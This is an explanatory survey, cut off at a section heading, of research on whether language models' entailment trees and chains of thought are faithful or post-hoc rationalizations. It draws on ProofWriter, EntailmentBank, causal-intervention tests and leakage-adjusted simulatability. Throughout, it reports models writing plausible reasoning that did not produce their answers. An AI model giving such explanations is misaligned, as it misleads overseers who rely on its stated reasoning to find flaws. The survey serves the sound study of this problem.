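# Whether generated entailment trees are post-hoc rationalizations of answers already chosen

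## Entailment trees and how a tree can relate to an answer

An entailment tree is an argument written out as a tree of ordinary sentences. The leaves are premises, which the argument takes as given. The inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and each should follow from the sentences directly below it. The root is the final conclusion. Language models can write these trees to accompany their answers, and a tidy proof makes an answer look better founded.

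Whether an entailment tree makes an answer better founded depends on how the model produced the tree. The model may have reached the answer by reasoning from the tree's premises to its conclusion. It may also have reached the answer some other way and then written a tree to fit, which makes the tree a post-hoc rationalization. Both processes can produce exactly the same text. The difference matters to anyone who oversees a model by reading its explanations, because a flaw in the tree is a flaw in the model's reasoning only if the model used the tree to reach its answer.

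### The Charlie tree

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, describe a system that reads a short list of facts and rules in English, answers a question about them and writes a proof of its answer. Their opening example asks whether someone called Charlie is quiet. With the root at the top, the proof looks like this:

```
Charlie is quiet
├── If someone is big and young then they are quiet
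├── Charlie is big
└── Charlie is young
    ├── Kind people are young
    └── Charlie is kind
        ├── If someone is blue then they are kind
        └── Charlie is blue
```

The tree has five leaves (two facts about Charlie and three rules), two intermediate conclusions ("Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young") and a root. Its three steps go from blue to kind, from kind to young, and from big and young to quiet. The list that the model reads also contains sentences that this proof doesn't use, such as "Erin is young" and "Dave is white", so the model must choose the premises.

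In Charlie's case "follows from" is strict, so anyone who accepts the five leaves has to accept the root. Most entailment trees are looser. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), who brought the format to question answering in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, count a step as an entailment if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer" from the sentences below it, which allows unstated background knowledge. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) use the word "proof" for convenience in *Entailer*, a later question-answering system, but warn in a footnote that their proofs lack the guarantees of formal deduction. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) criticizes work on entailment trees for largely avoiding the question of when a step is valid. "Proof" in this literature is best taken to mean any tree or graph a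 model offers in support of its answer, good or bad.

### Rule bases and science questions

The puzzle about Charlie comes from RuleTaker, a family of synthetic puzzles. To make each one, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, had a program generate a random theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules in formal logic, derive everything that follows from it, pick some statements to ask about, and translate the result into English with simple templates. The rules are arbitrary, for example that big people are rough and rough people are green, so knowledge of real people doesn't help solve the puzzles.

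In the original data, the answer to each question is true or false under a closed-world assumption, which means a statement that cannot be derived from the theory counts as false. Tafjord and colleagues added an open-world version for ProofWriter, in which such a statement is "unknown" unless the theory implies its negation. If the five leaves of the Charlie tree were the whole theory, "Charlie is quiet" would be true in both versions, while "Charlie is green" would be false in the closed world and unknown in the open one.

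Because a program built these theories, researchers have every correct answer and every valid proof. Some questions in the deepest ProofWriter set, which requires up to five steps, have more than 3,000 valid proofs. Even a flawless proof is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, since many other proofs would also be valid and the model may have used none of them.

The original RuleTaker model answered questions without writing proofs. It read the facts, the rules and a statement, and returned a single score for whether the statement was true or false. It was right about 99% of the time, both overall and on questions that required five steps of inference. Clark and colleagues left open whether to call this reasoning. Either way, a model can conclude from Charlie being blue that Charlie is quiet, without writing down the intermediate steps that Charlie is kind or young.

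The other main source of data is EntailmentBank, which Dalvi and colleagues built from grade-school science questions. One of them asks why astronauts need oxygen in the backpacks of their spacesuits, and the correct answer is that it helps them breathe in outer space. Annotators trained for the work took each question with its correct answer and built a tree under it from a stock of science facts, some as humble as "a human is a kind of animal", at about 20 minutes a question. There are 1,840 trees, with 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps on average, which makes the Charlie tree a typical specimen. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 nodes and 2.7 steps, but its total of 5,881 steps over 1,840 trees bears out the larger figures.)

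Before writing a tree in the EntailmentBank task, the model receives the question, the answer, and a hypothesis that combines them into one declarative sentence. It also receives sentences to build the tree from. In the easiest version, these are exactly the leaves of the annotators' tree. A harder version adds 15 to 20 distractors, and the hardest supplies a whole corpus. The model then writes the tree from the leaves upward. At the root, it writes only a label for the hypothesis, because the input already contains the full sentence.

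Later systems kept this arrangement. In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) build the tree one step at a time and stop when a step produces the hypothesis. In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) build the tree from both ends. Some of the system's modules take the hypothesis and one known fact and generate the missing premise, so the answer is an input to the tree's construction.

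An EntailmentBank tree therefore comes after the answer by design. The answer came from the answer key, not from a model, so the tree's leaf-to-root order is only an order of presentation and does not record how a model reached the answer. This is not a defect in the dataset, whose stated purpose is to show how an answer follows from known facts. Dalvi and colleagues also hope that such trees will help people understand and debug "the system's reasoning", but these trees are not enough for that, because a bad step in one reveals a weakness in the tree writer rather than how a question-answering system came to prefer one option over another.

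The existence of a tree is also weak evidence that its answer is correct. When Tafjord and colleagues were collecting bad proofs to train *Entailer*, they had an early version of their generator write proofs for the wrong answer options in EntailmentBank's questions. It produced one every time. For "A rabbit has six legs", it gave the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. The finished system has checks to filter out such proofs, but the generator alone would write something for any hypothesis.

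### Four causal arrangements

EntailmentBank shows one way a tree and an answer can be related. Arrows help distinguish it from other ways. Let Q be everything the model reads (the question with any facts and rules), T the tree, and A the answer. An arrow from one to another means that changing the first can change the second.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew diagrams of this sort for models that write free-text explanations. They call a model "rationalizing" if it generates the explanation from both the input and the answer, and "reasoning" if it uses the input alone. Rationalizing corresponds to Q → A → T, **answer causes tree**. The tree can also depend on the question, but the answer does not depend on the tree. The EntailmentBank task has this form, as does the version of ProofWriter that generates the answer and then the proof in one pass.

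Hase and colleagues use "reasoning" in a weaker sense than usual. One of their reasoning models learns both to answer and to explain, and does each from the input without seeing its output on the other task. The question is therefore a **common cause** of the answer and the explanation (A ← Q → T), so the two will often agree even though neither is derived from the other.

Most readers assume a **causal chain**, Q → T → A, in which the model generates the tree from the question and the answer depends on the question only through the tree. If the chain holds, the tree is a record of how the model found its answer.

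The last possibility is a chain with a **bypass**, which is Q → T → A plus a second arrow straight from Q to A. The tree has some influence, but the model can also get from question to answer without it. Language models naturally have this bypass because they can use all the earlier text, including the question, when they write each new word. The RuleTaker model shows how good the direct route can be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) found the same with checklists and similar structures in place of trees. Twelve models averaged 82% accuracy on one set of fact-checking problems with no intermediate structure. The paper also points out that a bypass is hard to spot because, if the direct route and the structure lead to the same answer, the model's answer will match the structure whether or not the model relied on it.

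Much of the evidence on these arrangements comes from studies of chain of thought, the free-form reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Chain of thought lacks a tree's fixed layout of premises and steps, but it too may rationalize an answer the model has already chosen, and researchers have tested it far more often.

A tree written before its answer may still be the product of an answer already chosen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) describes "bypass regimes", in which the reasoning reads plausibly but has almost no measurable effect on the answer.

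A researcher can distinguish these arrangements by intervening on the tree or the answer. In the Charlie example, the researcher could change "Charlie is young" to "Charlie is not young" in the tree, keep the facts, rules and question the same, and have the model answer again. Or, instead of editing the tree, the researcher could force the answer to "false" before the model writes any tree.

| Arrangement | Arrows | Answer after the edit to "Charlie is not young" | Tree after the answer is forced to "false" |
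|---|---|---|---|
| Answer causes tree | Q → A → T | Still true | Changes to suit "false" |
| Common cause | A ← Q → T | Still true | Same as before |
| Causal chain | Q → T → A | False (closed world) or unknown (open world) | Same as before |
| Chain with bypass | Q → T → A and Q → A | Could go either way | Same as before |

Under the causal chain, the answer has to change, because the last rule needs someone both big and young, and the edited tree no longer says that Charlie is young. With a bypass, the model still has the original facts that Charlie is blue, blue people are kind, and kind people are young, so it can work through them again and answer "quiet" despite the edit. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with every arrangement except the pure chain. If the answer changes, the tree has some influence, but there may also be a bypass. Forcing the answer can distinguish "answer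 causes tree" from a common cause, which editing the tree cannot do.

Real models tend to mix these structures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted models by a similar scheme in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, using chain of thought on tasks that included ProofWriter questions. Their categories are the chain, the common cause, "full connection" (the chain with a bypass) and "isolation", in which neither the reasoning nor the wording of the instructions affects the answer. On the ProofWriter questions, GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, fell into the full connection category. Replacing its reasoning with correct reasoning raised its accuracy from 52% to 78%, and replacing it with corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy to 43%, so the reasoning clearly affected its answers. But a hint in the instructions favouring a wrong answer also lowered accuracy slightly when the reasoning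 was held fixed.

A follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), classed GPT-4 as a causal chain on the same kind of question, but the results only weakly support that label. Corrupting the reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 71% to 63%, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning being its sole route to the answer, even though the corruption left part of the text intact. The test for a direct route changed the instructions but kept the facts and rules the same, so it could easily miss a model that took its answer directly from the facts. Fu and colleagues also report that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers come closer to a causal chain in general. The ProofWriter results don't show this gain. DeepSeek-R1, their example of such a model, lost about 11% of its accuracy when its reasoning was corrupted, compared with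 about 12% for GPT-4.

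## Deciding what to test: faithfulness, plausibility and validity

An entailment tree can be tested for validity, plausibility or faithfulness, which are easy to confuse because a good tree has all three. A tree is valid if each conclusion follows from the statements directly below it. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. A researcher can check validity from the text alone and measure plausibility by surveying readers. Whether a tree is a post-hoc rationalization is a question about faithfulness, which depends on the model as well as the text.

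### The Charlie tree again

Suppose a model correctly answers that Charlie is quiet. The table pairs two trees with different ways the model might have reached that answer. The full tree appears in the previous section. The short tree has a single step: Charlie is big, and anyone big and young is quiet, so Charlie is quiet.

| Tree | How the model reached "quiet" | Valid? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
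|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Inferred kind, then young, then quiet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Picked up in training that big people are often quiet, and went by that | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short | Applied the rule without checking that Charlie is young | No | To a hasty reader | Yes |
| Short | Inferred kind, then young, then quiet | No | To a hasty reader | In part |

In the second row, an overseer would find nothing wrong with the tree and miss the shortcut, which will fail on any big person who isn't quiet. The short tree is a worse argument, but in the third row it exposes a flaw, since a model that reasons this way will also call big old people quiet. In the last row, the model did use the rule and the fact that Charlie is big, but the tree leaves out the rest of its reasoning.

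A tree can also be valid without being plausible, like the proof that a rabbit has six legs, because validity doesn't require true premises. This hardly matters in the Charlie puzzles, where the facts are stipulated, but in science questions the truth of the leaves has to be checked separately.

### What readers can judge

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. For example, the trees in the first two rows of the table are the same word for word, so a reader has to rate them equally, yet only one is faithful. To tell which one, the reader would have to know how the model reached its answer, and as Jacovi and Goldberg write, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For similar reasons, nobody can write out the faithful explanations in advance and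 score a model against them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two less direct measures of faithfulness. The first relies on human-provided correct labels. A model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones, and a standard based on correct labels brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. The second is whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

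Goldberg later helped test readers directly, using free-form reasoning rather than trees. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took reasoning that two models had written for grade-school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence, to see which deletions changed its meaning. Then they showed 80 people the later sentence with four earlier ones and asked them to pick the only one whose deletion had changed the later sentence's meaning. Over 50 questions, people were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

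That task is in some ways harder than judging an entailment tree. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and without it the model made a different remark next. The sentence influenced what the model wrote, but it may have had no effect on the answer. An entailment tree at least specifies which sentences support which. But we need to test whether the model relied on those links, because reading the tree more carefully won't show it.

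### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation loses information because it approximates what happened inside the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will find one, and every method will fail a yes-or-no standard. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring instead how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. For entailment trees, this might mean reporting separately how often the answer depends on the tree in one-step questions and in five-step questions.

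Researchers don't agree on how to measure the degree. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests then in use, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that none of them holds for language models:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even a single model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. The rule puzzles offer a plainer counterexample. The original RuleTaker model and a version of ProofWriter that derives conclusions one at a time are both right about 99% of the time, by very different methods.
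- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
- Parts of the input contribute to the answer independently of one another. Tests that delete words and watch the answer rest on this assumption, and models sometimes keep their answer after losing all the words that should decide it. Trees break the assumption by design, because "Charlie is young" supports the root only together with "Charlie is big".

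Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out these assumptions so that others could dispute them, and did not endorse them. The objections are good reasons to repeat each run and to measure how much a harmless edit changes the answer before interpreting the effect of a harmful one, but they do not justify a return to relying on readers' judgments.

The choice of definition also affects the measured faithfulness rate. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three classifiers judged the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a hint had influenced the model. The classifiers' overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by up to 43.4 points on individual types of hint. The models' ranking also depended on the classifier. Faithfulness rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

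### Whether convincing explanations tend to be faithful

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give reasons to doubt that convincing explanations from language models are usually faithful, so plausibility may not be a useful clue to faithfulness. Developers train the models on vast amounts of human writing, then use human feedback to reward responses that people find coherent. Both stages favour explanations that sound right to people, whether or not they describe the model's own process. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that this pressure may even make explanations less faithful, but they report no experiment on it.

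Their main example is a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction really depends on the day of the week of the appointment. The doctor needs a faithful explanation, even if it is odd. A student who asks for the value of 5! may be better off with an unfaithful one. The model may have memorized 120, but 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 teaches the student how to calculate it. Herrewijnen and colleagues add actionability as a criterion, meaning how well an explanation helps people decide and act. They say it complements faithfulness but cannot replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to weigh, whose value does not depend on revealing how the model reached its conclusion. This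 is hard to reconcile with their first claim, because an argument can be worth weighing no matter who or what produced it.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, measured faithfulness and plausibility on the same free-form reasoning. For each step, they retrained the model just enough to weaken its knowledge of what the step contained, then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. The more the probability of the original answer fell, the more the answer depended on that knowledge. Separately, people rated how well steps supported the answer in a sample of 100 cases. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.15, rising to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps for which retraining had made the original answer more likely. The true relationship may be somewhat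 stronger, because the retraining is imprecise and a model may be able to reach the same answer in another way.

Plausibility and faithfulness are almost unrelated for a simpler kind of explanation, highlighted words. *ICE* (2026) compared three models' highlights with words that people had marked as important, on several hundred examples per model. The overlap did not correlate significantly with measured faithfulness, and no correlation coefficient exceeded 0.04 in absolute value.

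Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them, though it warns that the sample was small. GPT-4o, not people, judged plausibility, using human-written explanations as a reference. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, so part of the correlation may come from differences between models. *LExT* (2025) found a similar pattern on medical questions, with some models scoring well on both properties and others poorly on both. These findings don't contradict Tutek and colleagues. A better model may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful on average, even if the plausibility of any one tree is weak evidence that it is faithful.

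Model-written arguments can also change what people find plausible. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 pairs of commonsense questions and answers. The ratings shifted when people read a model's argument for or against the answer. People also have difficulty explaining their own behaviour. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

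### Competing meanings of "faithful"

A claim that a system produces faithful explanations can mean different things. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord and colleagues call a proof faithful if it consists of steps that the model actually took. The iterative version of their system derives a single conclusion from the facts and rules, adds it to them, and repeats until nothing new follows. It then looks for the question among its conclusions and assembles the proof from the steps it recorded. Another version writes the answer and the whole proof in one pass, and Tafjord and colleagues describe its proofs as post hoc rather than faithful.

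In *Entailer*, Tafjord and colleagues define a faithful chain of reasoning as one from which the answer follows. This is close to validity, and even the proof about the six-legged rabbit would pass. Later in the paper, they use "faithful" in a causal sense. The system normally chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof, so they count that proof as a faithful explanation of the choice. They also tried a version that compares the best proof-based answer with the best direct, proofless answer and picks the one with the higher confidence score. This version chose an answer other than the one with the best proof for 16.8% of the questions in one dataset and 14.2% in another. In the causal sense, the proofs of those chosen answers do not explain the choice, even where the answers follow from them.

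Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, apply the word to the links between steps in a chain of thought. What they call intra-chain faithfulness concerns "the logical dependencies between steps and their content correctness". To measure it, they cut the chain at several points and have a model write an alternative ending after each cut, with a deliberate error in it. The model then compares the two endings, and the faithfulness score F is the share of comparisons that the original wins. A second score, C, is for "CoT-to-answer consistency" (CoT is short for chain of thought). The model judges several times whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and C averages the probabilities it gives to "yes", counting a "no" as zero. The overall score is the product of the two:

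R = F × C

A chain that wins 90% of its comparisons and has a C of 0.8 therefore scores 0.72. Sun and colleagues call the method causal. Its interventions change the text that a model is judging, but they do not test whether a different chain would have led the model to a different answer.

In the second row of the Charlie table, the model reaches its answer by a shortcut and then writes the full tree. This tree is faithful by *Entailer*'s opening definition and would probably score well in FACT-E, but it is unfaithful in *ProofWriter*'s sense. Only *ProofWriter*'s sense settles whether the tree is a post-hoc rationalization.

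*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes that sense testable for a question, one reasoning step and a solution. A consistency-based definition compares the model's step and solution with the correct ones, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from post-hoc explanation. An intervention-based definition requires the solution to depend only on the reasoning step, whatever the question. This is the causal chain Q → T → A from the previous section. The full definition also requires the step to be correct. A test for rationalization should drop that condition, because a model can arrive at its answer through an incorrect step, as in the third row of the table.

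Some similar definitions would miss a bypass. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the concepts in a question that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. Suppose a model goes straight from "blue" and "big" to "quiet", without working out that Charlie is kind or young. Changing "blue" or "big" would change its answer, so the full tree would name the right facts about Charlie even though its intermediate conclusions played no part. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead starts from a graph of which steps support which, and counts an answer as less faithful the more it depends on steps outside its support in the graph. This definition suits trees better because a tree is already such a graph.

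Tutek and colleagues also distinguish contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from parametric faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches what the model draws on internally. A model could work out internally that Charlie is kind and young, settle on its answer, and only then include those facts in a tree. Editing the tree would not change the answer, but the tree would still be an accurate report. An editing experiment can therefore show that a tree did not produce an answer, but that does not show that the tree misdescribes how the model reached it.

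Broad labels can hide these differences. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts reasoning as unfaithful either if the model built it to justify a predetermined answer or if its steps lose their connection to the question or the answer. A total that combines the two doesn't show how many cases were rationalizations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in hallucination research, "faithfulness" can instead mean agreement with the user's input.

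### Human-written explanations as a standard

Researchers train models to imitate human-written "gold" explanations, and often score the results by how well they match, but many gold explanations are not valid. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, sampled 100 explanations from each of three datasets: WorldTree and QASC, which contain multiple-choice science questions, and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Expert annotators translated each explanation and its answer into formal logic, then judged whether the answer followed. WorldTree is especially relevant here because its science facts supply the leaves of EntailmentBank's trees.

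| Verdict (% of explanations, rounded) | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12 | 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Valid, but with redundant premises | 27 | 8 | 31 | 22 |
| Invalid, missing a plausible premise | 39 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Invalid, logical error | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Invalid, no discernible argument | 16 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

On average, 58% of the explanations were invalid. One QASC explanation is that chordates belong to the vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. The same reasoning would prove that cats are dogs because both have fur. The conclusion is also false, since vertebrates are a group of chordates. A milder case from WorldTree explains why a bean plant's seed type does not change with its environment. Its premises are that seed type is inherited and that the environment affects acquired characteristics, but it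 omits the premise that the environment affects only acquired characteristics.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The two annotators chose the same verdict on about 72% of the examples they shared. The unrounded percentages fit counts out of 49 or 51, which suggests that each column is based on about 50 explanations rather than 100. The standard is also strict. If an explanation may leave out a plausible premise, as people's explanations usually do, 68% pass. Valentino and colleagues also did not examine EntailmentBank's trees, whose annotators had to state each intermediate conclusion. Still, a model that imitates explanations like these will learn to write arguments that have gaps but look complete to people.

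Better gold explanations would not solve the problem of faithfulness. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) used a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, to find faults in explanations from the same three datasets, and had language models repair them. With GPT-4, the validity of the explanations improved by 48%, 43% and 35% on the three datasets within ten rounds of repair. Some of the initial failures were only syntax errors in the translation into logic. The repairs improved the arguments for answers that were already known, but they could not make the explanations better records of how any model had reached those answers.

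The results for *ProofWriter* show that a match with a reference proof is weak evidence of how the system reached its answer. Tafjord and colleagues tested both versions of the system on questions that need up to five steps, counting a proof as correct only if it exactly matched a reference proof. Under the closed-world assumption, the version whose proofs they call post hoc scored 97.2%, and the version that records its own steps scored 95.4%. Using these scores to measure faithfulness would therefore favor the wrong version. The ranking reversed when the test proofs were deeper than any in training, although neither version had changed how it produced proofs. A poor match is equally inconclusive, because a faithful account of a wrong answer should differ from the reference.

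Human ratings have the same limitation. Tafjord and colleagues had six annotators compare *Entailer*'s one-step proofs with explanations from an earlier system, Macaw, for 100 correctly answered questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations, and they preferred Entailer's by 57% to 23%. This is good evidence that Entailer writes better arguments. But the annotators saw only the finished text, so they would have had no reason to rate the same proofs differently if the system had picked its answers at random and written the proofs afterwards.

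## Checking which comes first: explaining before or after answering

Whether a model wrote the tree before or after the answer is the easiest thing to find out about how it produced the tree. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If such a model gives the answer first, it chose that answer before writing any of the tree.

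### The two factorizations

Let x be everything the model reads, a its answer and t its tree. In **predict-then-explain**, the model draws an answer given the question, then a tree given both:

p(a, t | x) = p(a | x) × p(t | a, x)

In **explain-then-predict**, it draws a tree given the question, then an answer given both:

p(a, t | x) = p(t | x) × p(a | t, x)

Any joint distribution over answers and explanations can be factored with either one first, so we can't infer anything about causes from the equations alone, but it does matter which factors the model samples from.

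Suppose a model answers that "Charlie is quiet" is true and then writes the full tree, as the one-pass version of ProofWriter does. It drew the answer from p(a | x), which doesn't depend on the tree t. If a researcher stopped the model before it began the tree, or made it write a different one, the answer would still be "true".

If the model writes the tree t first, the answer a comes from p(a | t, x), which is conditioned on both the tree and the question x. The tree can then affect the answer, but it doesn't have to, because the model can still answer from x alone. It may have chosen "true" before it wrote anything.

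*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explaining automated decisions in mobile networks, uses the explain-then-predict factorization and notes that an explanation written first can be a cause of the answer. It keeps an explanation only if the correct label can be recovered from the explanation and the input together. This does not show that the explanation mattered, because an empty explanation would also pass whenever the input alone is enough to recover the label.

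The rule for predict-then-explain also has an exception, because it assumes that the system generates one output and keeps it. If the system writes a tree for each of several answers and keeps the answer with the best tree, as Entailer normally does, the trees affect the choice even though each was written after its answer.

### Both orders on one-sentence explanations

Camburu et al. (2018) compared the two orders in *e-SNLI*, using free-text explanations, which are much simpler than trees. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". An annotator explained that holding a stick means using your hands. The annotators already knew the correct labels when they wrote their explanations.

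The answer-first model chose a label and then generated an explanation from the two sentences and that label. The explanation-first system used two separately trained networks. One read the sentences and wrote an explanation, and the other read only the explanation and chose a label. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test examples by hand.

| Design | Correct labels (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
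|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0 | – |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7 | 64.3 |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced much better explanations. The models also differed in ways other than order. Camburu and colleagues tuned the answer-first model for label accuracy and the explanation-first models for explanation quality, and only one model had attention, a mechanism for focusing on particular words of the input. They concluded that a correct label from the explanation-first system deserves more trust because it is more likely to be based on the right reasons.

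A good objection to this conclusion is that the explanation may only be carrying an answer the first network had already worked out, even though the system has the structure of a causal chain. As Kumar and Talukdar (2020) point out in *NILE*, the first network must infer the correct label before it can write an explanation for it. The second network never sees the original sentences, so its label has to come from the explanation, but it may not need the explanation's argument. Explanations for different labels tend to have different forms. "A implies B" suggests entailment, while "A does not imply B" suggests neutral, so the second network can recognize the form and ignore the argument.

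Entailment trees are especially prone to this problem because the root of a tree for a science question states the answer. A model could copy the root and ignore every premise. To test whether the premises and intermediate conclusions affect the model's answer, a researcher has to change them as well as the root.

Answer-first explanations soon became convincing. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained the language model T5 to write a label followed by the word "explanation" and a reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. Their largest model reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI. Human raters judged that 90% of its explanations supported its labels, compared with 78% for the dataset's human-written explanations.

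That model could learn to answer without learning much about explaining. When Narang and colleagues removed most of the human explanations from its e-SNLI training data but kept all the labels, its accuracy stayed roughly constant while its explanations became less like human ones. They warn that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", which the raters could not have detected.

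### An explanation for every possible answer

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, makes its answer depend on competing explanations. A separate generator writes an explanation supporting each label (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Another model then scores the labels using the explanations and the original sentences. In the Charlie example, this would mean writing the best available tree for "Charlie is quiet" and another for "Charlie is not quiet", then comparing them.

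NILE was almost as accurate as a system that chose the label first and then looked up the matching explanation (about 91% against 91.5%). Kumar and Talukdar tested whether NILE's choice depended on the content of the explanations by replacing them with explanations of the same form from other examples. The accuracy of an early version fell only slightly, from about 92% to between 88% and 90%. That version apparently used the form of the explanations to work out which label each one stood for, and then chose a label based on the original sentences.

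The researchers then trained NILE to score an example's own explanation above randomly chosen ones of the same form. After this, replacing each explanation with one from another example reduced accuracy from 91% to between 32% and 35%, about the level of guessing among three labels. The drop is large, but it may not show that NILE evaluates the reasoning in an explanation. The replacements are usually about something else, so a model could pass the test by checking only the topic. A harder test would swap in an explanation about the same people and objects with one faulty step.

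### Explanations that give away the answer

Another way to evaluate explanations is to measure whether they help an observer predict the model's answers. The simplest measure is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. But an explanation that just repeats the answer would score very well. Hase and colleagues therefore proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). An explanation "leaks" if the observer can use it to predict the model's answer without seeing the question.

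For each example, let c be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer correctly from the question and explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let b be the same for a prediction from the question alone. Then:

LAS₀ = average of (c − b) over explanations that don't leak

LAS₁ = average of (c − b) over explanations that leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here is a made-up set of ten explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Change in accuracy |
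|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 2 | 1 | 2 | −50 points |
| All | 10 | 9 | 8 | +10 points |

The explanations seem to help overall, but the LAS is (25 − 50) / 2 = −12.5 points. All the benefit came from explanations that gave away the answer, and the others did harm. The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since two explanations count as much as the other eight. This uneven weighting matters in practice because most explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations.

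They used a T5 model as the observer and compared human explanations with four designs:

| Source of the explanation | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Written from the question, separately from the answer | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Written from the question and the model's answer | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Written from the question, then used to choose the answer | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Written for every possible answer, then used to choose | 6.7 | 10.3 |

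Explanations written for a particular answer scored higher on LAS than those written from the question alone, whether or not the model used explanations to choose its answer. This makes sense, because a text written to support an answer should be a good guide to it. When the model wrote explanations from the question and the answer it had already chosen, they matched the human score on e-SNLI, even though they couldn't have affected that choice. A good LAS therefore doesn't show that an explanation produced the answer.

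LAS would also be awkward to apply to entailment trees. Nearly every tree for a science question leaks the answer, because its root contains it, so LAS₀ would depend on the few unusual trees that don't. Removing the root wouldn't help much if the last premise still pointed to the answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a newer model's explanations also help other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same for explanations addressed to users and for reasoning traces, so an explanation does not have to come before the answer to help in this way.

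### Whether answers and explanations use the same information

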